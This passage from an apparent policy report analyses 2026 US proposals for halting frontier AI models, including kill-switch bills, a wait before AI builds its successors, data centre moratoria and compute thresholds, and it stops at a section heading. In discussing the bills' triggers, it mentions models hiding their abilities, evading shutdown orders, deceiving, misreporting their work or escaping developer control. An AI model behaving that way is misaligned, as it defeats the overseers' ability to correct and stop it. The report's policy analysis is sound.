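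The Cato Institute considers this arrangement worse than formal licensing, even though it expects licensing to bring regulatory capture and political favouritism. An agency such as the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Under a vetting law passed by Congress, officials would also have to justify a restriction publicly, and companies could criticise it and appeal. After the Fable 5 suspension, nobody outside knew what had made the model too dangerous or what had made it safe enough again. Cato concludes that an administration with an unwritten standard and a choice of legal tools can punish any company it dislikes.

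This objection is largely right. As De Mooy suggested, officials could keep the tests secret and publish the levels that trigger a review. They could also publish who runs the review and how a company can contest the result. Cato's comparison makes formal licensing look a little better than it is, given how much review times vary within the FDA. In an emergency, an official may have to act on a phone call and write the reasons later. A law could allow this and set a deadline for the written reasons.

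In the autumn the administration added another voluntary agreement instead. The six companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that President Trump described the companies as "policing each other". The companies also promised to bring in outside experts who can raise the alarm, which goes further than the Biden administration's similar 2023 pact. None of these commitments lets anyone outside a company stop a release.

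### Who could stop a model under the bills

Several proposals would put an emergency power into law. They differ mainly in who may use it and how much proof they require.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it | Error it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | An imminent catastrophic risk | False approval, once the danger is plain |
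| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Deception, loss of control, or harm already done | False approval, after release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of a listed kind | False rejection |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody can block a release | No trigger; every covered model gets a test with a deadline | False rejection through delay |

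Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

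Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Congress would receive every order, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

These rules address most of Cato's complaints about the June suspension. The act would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But that might not have prevented the order of 12 June, because the Commerce Department could have argued that the order was meant instead to keep sensitive technology from foreign intelligence services.

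For the invented release, a 45-day halt would cost $2.5 billion. Under the break-even rule, a halt that removed the danger would be worth ordering if the chance of a million deaths was above about 1 in 5,300. The bill's standard is much stricter because the risk must be "imminent", meaning present or impending. Suppose a model had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a million deaths within a few years. The break-even rule would block its release, since the limit was about 1 in 650, but the Secretary would struggle to show that the deaths were impending. The emergency power therefore covers dangers that have become obvious. The bill would leave tail risks to the outside verifiers, whose findings would not stop a release.

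The fines may also be too small. The act caps them at $10 million per violation per day. If the developer of the hypothetical release keeps half of its benefits, it earns about $27 million a day, so it could pay the fine and continue the violation. However, a court might count several violations each day. Wilful violations would also be crimes, and the threat of prosecution would probably worry executives more than the fines.

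The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a company to shut down or slow a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. Possible triggers include a model hiding its abilities, evading a shutdown order, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

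The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and, in general, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines can reach $20 million a day, which is still less than the hypothetical developer would earn. The bill's most valuable provision may be the requirement that companies build a way to shut a model down, because a shutdown order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. On a Friday evening in June, Anthropic could switch its models off for everyone, but not for foreigners alone.

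The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are a fifth and a tenth, respectively, of those in the FRONTIER Act. They would let officials act earlier in a spreading cyberattack, when a shutdown could still prevent most of the harm. They would do less against a pathogen, because by the tenth death the disease would keep spreading even if the model were shut down. A trigger based on deception could catch a dangerous model before anyone was hurt, but it might also be set off by a model that misreports its work for a mundane reason. The bill leans towards stopping models, and would probably produce more false rejections than the FRONTIER Act.

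Anthropic's position has shifted. On 10 June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later the government shut off Anthropic's newest models without any such protection.

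The framework that Anthropic published with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the House bill. It would apply to developers that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would address the case of a company that can afford to pay a daily fine.

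The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn is narrower. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Automated research is no longer a ground for blocking.

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

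Anthropic's experience in June gives it an obvious reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. A judge would also protect companies with less influence in Washington. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so speed need not be a problem. The weakness is again the requirement that a risk be "imminent". The aviation regulator that Amodei took as his model can refuse to certify an aircraft without showing that it is about to crash. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Judges would therefore have no precedent for recognising such a risk beforehand.

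OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, does the most to prevent delay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test each covered model before release, but it could not block one, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the testing body's staff and tools limit how effective such a rule can be. If the centre could finish testing only three of every five models by the deadline, the other two could be released before their tests were complete. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the tests meant to replace them would take years to develop.

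Congress could set a deadline for each review but let the regulator extend it once, for stated reasons, if early results looked bad. Developers would still know the longest possible wait, and models would be less likely to miss a full test because the regulator was short of staff.

### A wait before AI builds better AI

These proposals all cover models that customers use or that have already become dangerous. Amodei's November essay proposes an earlier delay. Developers now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and he expects a model may soon be able to build its successor without people, which is called recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and much stronger model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*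 (2026).

The rule guards against a false approval inside the company. A model with a hidden fault could pass the fault on to its successor before anyone noticed, and a review at public release would come too late. Customers would lose little at first, because they could use the new model during the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company takes 120 days to build a model and each model halves the time needed for the next. Five generations would take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, or under eight months in total. If the company had to stop work for 90 days between generations, the five would take more than 19 months, and it could never produce more than about four a year, however good its models became. In practice it would keep working with older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

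Anthropic has voluntarily begun a short version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it does not use the model for research into making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. That line is hard to draw because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant.

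Amodei would combine the waiting period with risk assessments, outside testing, permanent evaluators inside the companies and a power to block training or internal use as well as release. This goes well beyond the draft bill his company, Anthropic, was circulating weeks earlier. Mowshowitz supports the assessments but thinks a reluctant company could easily game them. He says Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and uses another for its real decisions.

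Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects instead that the plan depends on officials who would hold enormous power that nobody has taught them to use well, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. The June suspension supports his point about officials, but it is also a reason to limit their power by statute.

The greatest difficulty is foreign competition. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months and calls even his own six-week delay very substantial. If each wait delayed American companies by a full 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. He wants a wider agreement that includes China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports his warning that such an agreement would have to address the risk of secret cheating.

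## How data centre permits are decided and delayed

An official who wanted to slow AI down could also refuse permits for the data centres it runs in. In 2026 the governors of New York and Texas and many counties and cities paused data centre approvals, but they did so because of electricity bills, water and noise, and rarely because of what the computers might be used for.

### The approvals, in order

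Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre on farmland outside an American town. It would use about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, based on the conversion rate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

The developer first needs the right to use the land for a data centre. If the zoning code already allows data centres there, officials only check the plans against the code. If the code allows them by special permit, a board holds a hearing and decides whether the project meets listed standards, usually on noise, traffic, height and effects on neighbours. Otherwise the developer has to ask elected officials to rezone the land, and they can refuse for broader reasons. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that projects stopped by public opposition are usually stopped at this early stage, and that developers in the cases it studied had not yet invested in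 physical infrastructure.

Some projects then need an environmental review. Federal law covers only those with federal land, money or permits, but laws in New York and California also cover private projects that need state or local approval. Texas has no such law. In a full review, an agency describes the effects on air, water, noise and traffic, compares alternatives and takes public comments.

The local water utility decides whether it can supply the site, and the developer may need state permits to draw from a river or aquifer, discharge used water or build on wetlands. At 80 per cent of capacity, the site would use about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. Evaporative cooling commonly takes about 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need 1.26 billion litres a year, as much as about 3,000 American households. A closed-loop system, which reuses its water, avoids most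 of this water use but takes more electricity. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building.

The backup generators need an air permit. The federal limit for large emergency diesel engines is 6.4 grams of smog-forming pollutants per kilowatt-hour, and regulators normally assume that such an engine could run for 500 hours a year. Generators able to power the whole site could emit 100,000 kilowatts × 500 hours × 6.4 grams, or 320 tonnes a year. A new site in a clean-air area needs the strictest federal review at 227 tonnes. Developers usually avoid that review by accepting a legal cap on running time, and a cap of 100 hours would cut the total to 64 tonnes. Such limits are contentious. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that a dispute over using diesel generators to keep data centres online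 around the clock helped stall an Illinois bill in late 2026.

Finally, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and lists the upgrades it would need. State regulators decide who pays for them. This often matters most to residents, because a utility may spread the cost over everyone's bills. Virginia's audit commission estimated that growth in demand, mostly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, after inflation. According to a Politico poll that Uptime Institute cites, support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills.

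Most of these effects are local, and officials can measure them before or soon after the site opens. They can put a noise meter at the property line, read the water meter and set the generators' running hours in the permit. If an estimate turns out wrong, they can usually tighten the conditions.

### Why a remote catastrophe is hard to cite

A developer who is refused a special permit can go to court. In most states, the judge asks whether the board applied the standards in its code and had substantial evidence for its findings. A traffic study or an acoustic engineer's testimony counts as evidence, but a resident's general fear usually does not. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a Texas city could not rely on neighbours' unsubstantiated fears to require a special permit for a group home.

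A board would struggle to justify refusing a permit because the site might one day train a dangerous model. Its code probably has no standard that covers the risk, and it would have no evidence linking the building to that harm. The owner might rent the computers to a bank, and a developer who wanted to train a dangerous model could do so in the next county, so approving the building adds almost no risk.

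Environmental review gives agencies little more room to consider the risks of models trained in a data centre. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that federal regulators did not have to study the psychological harm that neighbours of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant might suffer from fear of another accident, because the law covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that an agency reviewing a crude oil railway did not have to study the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. A pathogen that a third party designs with a model trained in a data centre is much less closely connected to the building than refining was to the railway.

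Elected officials have more freedom when they refuse to rezone land, because courts generally accept any decision that reasonable people could debate. But a refusal may not last. The township of Saline, Michigan, turned down a $16 billion data centre, and the developer and landowners sued, arguing that it was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled, and construction began within weeks of the vote, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). Lawsuits can also undo approvals. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a very large data centre complex in Prince William County because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

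A legislature faces fewer of these obstacles because it can write a new criterion into law, or pause permits while it studies one, without proving anything about a particular site.

### New York's pause and the stricter bill

On 4 June 2026 the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would halt state permits for a year for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It would also require an environmental report and new electricity and water rates for large sites. The bill exempts projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

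Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but on 14 July she issued an executive order that made New York the first state to impose a statewide pause on data centres. For sites that can use 50 megawatts or more, the order stops the state environmental agency from processing discretionary permits, which are those it can refuse on its own judgement. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that developers can still get routine permits, which the agency issues to anyone who qualifies. The order does not affect local permits. It exempts applications that were complete before it took effect, as well as sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research.

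The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study covering energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, but not the risks of AI models. Hochul has said this should take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The order's stated aim is to keep ordinary customers from paying for grid upgrades. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, more than 8 of them in 2025.

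The pause probably stopped less than the headlines suggested, because New York had not been a destination for the largest sites (AP, *New York won’t build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Davis Polk advised clients to consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts. If Hochul signs the legislature's bill, staying below that threshold would no longer be enough, since two 45-megawatt sites would both exceed the bill's limit. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

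### Texas and the states that may follow

Texas, the second-largest data centre market in the country, has far more at stake. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to connect no new data centres until they had audited the projects in the queue. The audit covers each project's funding and tax breaks, power and water use, ownership, and steps to protect neighbours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT also postponed Batch Zero, a study to determine how much power a first group of projects could have.

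National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* objects that the governor listed what information to collect but not what would pass, so a developer could answer every question in full and still not know whether the answers were good enough. Critics found the same fault in the federal review of AI models, and it creates the same risk of favouritism here. The article also says the audit should help serious developers by clearing out speculative requests, which seems right only if the agencies finish it soon.

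The directive also has large gaps. It could delay about 300 large projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), but a site that generates its own power can avoid the grid. A site in El Paso can also avoid ERCOT's grid because the city is outside ERCOT's area (WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026)).

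| Measure | Sites covered | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill, vetoed in April 2026 | More than 20 MW | New data centres | November 2027 |
| New York executive order | 50 MW or more | Discretionary state environmental permits | When the state finishes its study |
| New York bill, unsigned | 20 MW or more | State environmental permits | After one year |
| Texas directive | Projects seeking to join the main grid | Grid connections | When the audit ends |
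| New Mexico proposal | Large sites | Construction | Possibly after 18 months |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her state's moratorium bill because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. By June, 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

The November elections made more pauses likely. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, promised a moratorium, an end to tax breaks and a say for local communities. She can probably extend the existing pause on her own authority, but the other two promises will need approval from the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has pledged to pause large projects on her first day.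 State representative Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium there in July, when colleagues said it had no chance of passing. She now worries that late converts will weaken the rules that follow it. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) quotes her accusing House leaders of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them".

### Local pauses and what the counts measure

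Counties and cities have moved faster than states. By August 2026 they had passed more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centres, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures are temporary pauses while officials write standards. A county that has never had a data centre may well have no rule on noise from cooling fans, and it would struggle to defend a refusal until it wrote one.

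Several firms count the projects that opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that were "blocked or delayed", which could include both sites that opened a few months late and sites that will never be built. Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that of the 16 stopped projects that Relae, another firm, recorded in the third quarter, local governments formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

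| Counter | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130bn |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | Cancelled after opposition | Not given | $130bn |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped by opposition | 16 | $64bn |

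TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the second Data Center Watch figure, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the Heatmap figure. Heatmap's total is twice Relae's for the same three months.

The groups that publish these totals sell or promote information about political risk, so they benefit if the risk looks large. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security company, and offers weekly updates on the "political risks" to projects, though it describes its research as objective and nonpartisan. Heatmap says its own total is probably too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. But a total based on announced investment can also be too high. Some of these projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, money or a customer, and developers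 who withdraw have little reason to say why.

The upward trend is more reliable than any of the totals. Heatmap counted six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 2025 cancellations totalled 4.7 gigawatts. Relae's third-quarter count rose from seven to 16 in a year.

### The federal push, Britain and Ireland

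The federal government has been trying to speed up its permits. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order covering data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and the power plants and lines that serve them. It told agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review, look for ways to simplify wetlands permits and offer federal land. It also told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise rules that slow construction. That September the agency said it would let developers build the non-emitting parts of a site before they had an air permit.

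The order covers only part of the process, because it can't change local zoning and many private sites need no federal permit. The president's December 2025 order asking Congress to override state AI laws largely excluded state rules on data centre infrastructure. The federal government has more influence over electricity. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to consider standard rules for connecting large users to the transmission grid. Such rules could shorten the longest wait in the process.

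A Senate permitting bill would make federal approval easier for energy projects. It would also bar utilities from charging households and other businesses for new plants and lines that serve data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers* (2026) by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favours fossil fuels. *Vecinos de Brooklyn piden a Hakeem Jeffries frenar la reforma* (El Diario NY, 2026) reports that opponents in Brooklyn want to preserve environmental reviews and New York's power to refuse water-quality certification for projects that need federal permits. That power is one of the few ways a state can block a federally approved project.

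Britain's national government can overrule local councils on planning. It classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and ministers have since approved several that councils had refused. Overruling councils has not always saved time. Campaigners challenged the approval of a 90-megawatt site at Iver, west of London, because ministers had not required a full environmental assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that the permission should be quashed.

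Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and in the early 2020s the grid operator largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced this de facto pause with conditions. A large new data centre must have generation or storage able to match its demand and cover most of its yearly use with additional renewable power. These conditions are expensive to meet, but a developer can read them and decide whether to go ahead.

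### Delay from permits and delay from power

A project's approvals, power and equipment can advance at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose the 100-megawatt site needs 18 months for permits, 48 months for a grid connection and 24 months for construction. Construction has to start by month 24 to finish when the power arrives, which leaves six months to spare after the permits. Faster permits would not bring the opening forward, and a 12-month permit pause would delay it by six months. If the pause stopped the grid study instead, as in Texas, the opening would be delayed by the full 12 months.

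Grid connections often do take that long. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that connecting a site of more than 100 megawatts could take up to seven years. Developers that build their own power plants may have to wait for gas turbines. By the end of 2025, the manufacturer GE Vernova had sold out of them through 2028. Large transformers can take more than two years to arrive. Sightline, the research firm behind the figures in Axios' February report, found that power was still a constraint, but developers who had signed contracts for power and equipment early were opening sites quickly. Nearly 6 gigawatts of capacity opened in 2025.

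Much of the queue for power consists of projects that nobody will build. A developer may apply in several places for one project and build wherever the power comes first. Developers have asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on its grid, and about 90 per cent of that is for data centres. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counts only 65 gigawatts of data centres operating in the whole country. To deter speculative applications, Ohio regulators have since 2025 required large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. The utility AEP Ohio's queue then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This charge seems better than a freeze because it doesn't hold up serious projects.

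Cleanview, which sells its data, dates construction starts from satellite images. Starts fell from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 gigawatts in the third, as local pauses multiplied. But third-quarter starts were still 55 per cent higher than a year earlier, and developers started 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three buildings accounted for more than a third of October's total, so one month's figure can be misleadingly high or low.

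Opposition had not stopped the national boom by late 2026. Developers started building 38 gigawatts of capacity in the year to October, twice as much as in the year before. The pauses could still slow growth later, because a data centre that opens today was decided on about two years ago. Nine states that together hold 41 per cent of planned capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause.

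### Do projects move?

Cancellations often come before construction starts, so a developer can take the same money, chips and customers to another county. New York's 50-megawatt cut-off and the gaps in the Texas directive also give developers ways to build without leaving the state. The clearest case of movement between countries is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with efficiency standards and a small quota. Meanwhile Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, grew from almost nothing into one of the region's largest markets.

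If a refused data centre is built elsewhere in the country, the country loses much less than the announced investment. The harm also moves, and it may grow if the new site has a dirtier grid or less water. Moving gets harder as more states pause new data centres at once, and the national moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would leave only foreign sites.

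### What a year's delay costs at 100 megawatts

Cleanview estimates that the data centres started so far in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Developers started 24.7 gigawatts from April to October and 38 gigawatts in the 12 months to October, so the 2026 total so far lies between the two. The cost is therefore roughly $26 million to $40 million per megawatt, or $2.6 billion to $4 billion for the 100-megawatt site. The rest of the example uses $3.3 billion.

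Suppose the $3.3 billion site would earn 15 per cent a year and investors could get 10 per cent elsewhere. A year's delay before construction costs them the 5 per cent difference, or $165 million. If the building is finished and full of chips but has no power for a year, they lose the whole 15 per cent, or $495 million. A delay at the zoning stage therefore costs investors about a third as much as the same delay at the grid stage. Customers also lose by getting the computing power later. If their loss equals the investors' loss, the early delay costs $330 million in total.

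If data centres nationwide cause $25 billion a year in environmental and health damage, that averages about $38 million a year per 100 megawatts across the 65 gigawatts now operating. The average falls to about $20 million if the $25 billion also covers the 58 gigawatts under construction.

Charging the developer for grid upgrades removes the cost to residents. A $100 million upgrade would cost $200 per household if a utility spread it over 500,000 households, but would add only 3 per cent to the project's cost if the developer paid. A local property tax of 1 per cent, with no exemptions, would also bring in $33 million in the first year, and less as the chips lost value. Many states give up a large part of this revenue to attract data centres, and ending those tax breaks would do more for a town than delaying the data centre by a year.

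| Effect of a one-year pause before construction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investors' lost profit | −$165m |
| Customers' loss, if equal | −$165m |
| Environmental and health harm postponed | +$20m to $38m |
| Local tax postponed, a transfer from the developer | $33m |

On these figures, a pause that only postpones the site costs far more than it saves, and the assumed damage would have to be at least eight times as large to change that. The case for a pause depends on what officials do with the time. If a year's study led to rules that halved a $38 million yearly harm for 20 years, the savings would be $380 million, or about $200 million today if future savings are discounted at 7 per cent a year. That would cover the investors' loss but not the customers' loss as well. Officials would also have to show that they couldn't write the rules while still issuing permits. That is sometimes true,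 because later changes to the zoning code usually don't apply to a project that has started building. But officials can attach limits on water, noise and generator hours to each permit they issue in the meantime.

The result changes if power is the bottleneck, because a short permit pause might cost almost nothing if the site could not have opened for four years anyway. New York's order is therefore easier to defend than the Texas directive, since the order stops permits but keeps the grid queue moving while officials work out who should pay for upgrades.

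Some of the 2026 pauses were over-cautious by this measure, mainly those with no end date and no published standard. But many local refusals were a reasonable way to protect residents, because the benefits of a data centre go mostly to its owners and to customers around the world, while the neighbours get the noise and possibly higher electricity bills. A developer that offers to pay for its own power lines and limit its noise will sometimes change a county board's mind.

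## Proposals to license large computing facilities

No standard lets a county board refuse a data centre because of the models its owner might train there, but a legislature could write one. Several proposals would require official approval for the building, the chips in it or the company that rents them out, as well as for the models.

A large data centre takes years to build, needs a grid connection that its owner has to request early, and is visible to satellites. A trained model is a file, and officials can do very little if someone copies it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, fills a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

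The chips are also hard to get in secret. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. Officials can limit computation before training starts.

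The weakness of licensing computing facilities is that their danger depends on what people run in them. The same chips can train a model that helps design a pathogen or one that reads hospital scans, and the owner can switch between the two in an afternoon. A rule based only on the facility therefore restricts both uses. Restricting only the dangerous one requires someone to check what the chips are running.

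### From megawatts to training runs

A site's power supply sets a rough upper limit on the training it can do:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With its share of the servers and cooling, it draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 71,000 of them. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of full speed. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site performs

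71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

about twice the 10²⁶ at which the state laws start to cover a model. A 20-megawatt site would need about 200 days to reach 10²⁶.

Newer chips perform more operations per watt. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, and each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. With another 15 per cent for cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts.

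| Site | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, H100 | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 41 |
| 100 MW, Blackwell | 48,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| 20 MW, H100 | 14,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 200 |
| 20 MW, Blackwell | 9,600 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 120 |

These figures count operations on 16-bit numbers. The same chips do about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a rule should state which it counts. The table also assumes that the whole site works on one training run. If a developer rented only a tenth of the 100-megawatt Blackwell site, the run would take 240 days. A megawatt threshold therefore identifies sites that could train a frontier model, though most of them may never do so.

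### Halting construction until Congress acts

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House in June, is the main American proposal that ties data centre construction to AI safety. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide, including those already under construction. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or racks drawing at least 20 kilowatts each, and sites of any size used for AI models "at scale", a term it does not define.

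The halt would last until Congress had passed laws on three subjects:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent job losses.
- New data centres could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities affected could reject them.

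One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress alone would therefore decide whether the conditions had been met, and no developer could meet them by building a better site. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The economist Daniel Lacalle objects that Congress would take far too long to agree on all the bill's conditions, and his *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* (2026) calls it an open-ended ban in practice. He is right that it has no end date. The condition on approving products is the most achievable, since Amodei proposed in June that the federal government have the power to block releases. It is much harder to see what law could "prevent job displacement".

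The bill's sponsors want to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. But the bill would leave existing data centres running. If a tenth of the 65 gigawatts of data centre capacity now operating in the United States were used to train models on H100s, it could complete about 580 training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year. The moratorium would mainly stop developers from moving to much larger runs.

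The earlier example put the cost of delaying a 100-megawatt site by a year at $330 million. Developers started building 38 gigawatts in the year to October, equivalent to 380 such sites, so delaying a year's starts by a year would cost about $125 billion. At $13 million per life, the delay would be worth that cost if it cut the chance of a million deaths by about 1 percentage point, or the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 830,000. The bill quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Anyone who accepts that estimate would need to believe only that the halt would reduce the risk very slightly to think it worth the cost. But a halt might not reduce the risk at all if it moved the same training abroad, or postponed it while nobody worked on safety.

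Support grew after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 17 November, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called for a nationwide moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). At the same event, Chellie Pingree of Maine stressed energy prices and pollution. A law that resolved those complaints might satisfy many of the bill's supporters without reducing catastrophic risk.

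### Licensing the companies that rent out chips

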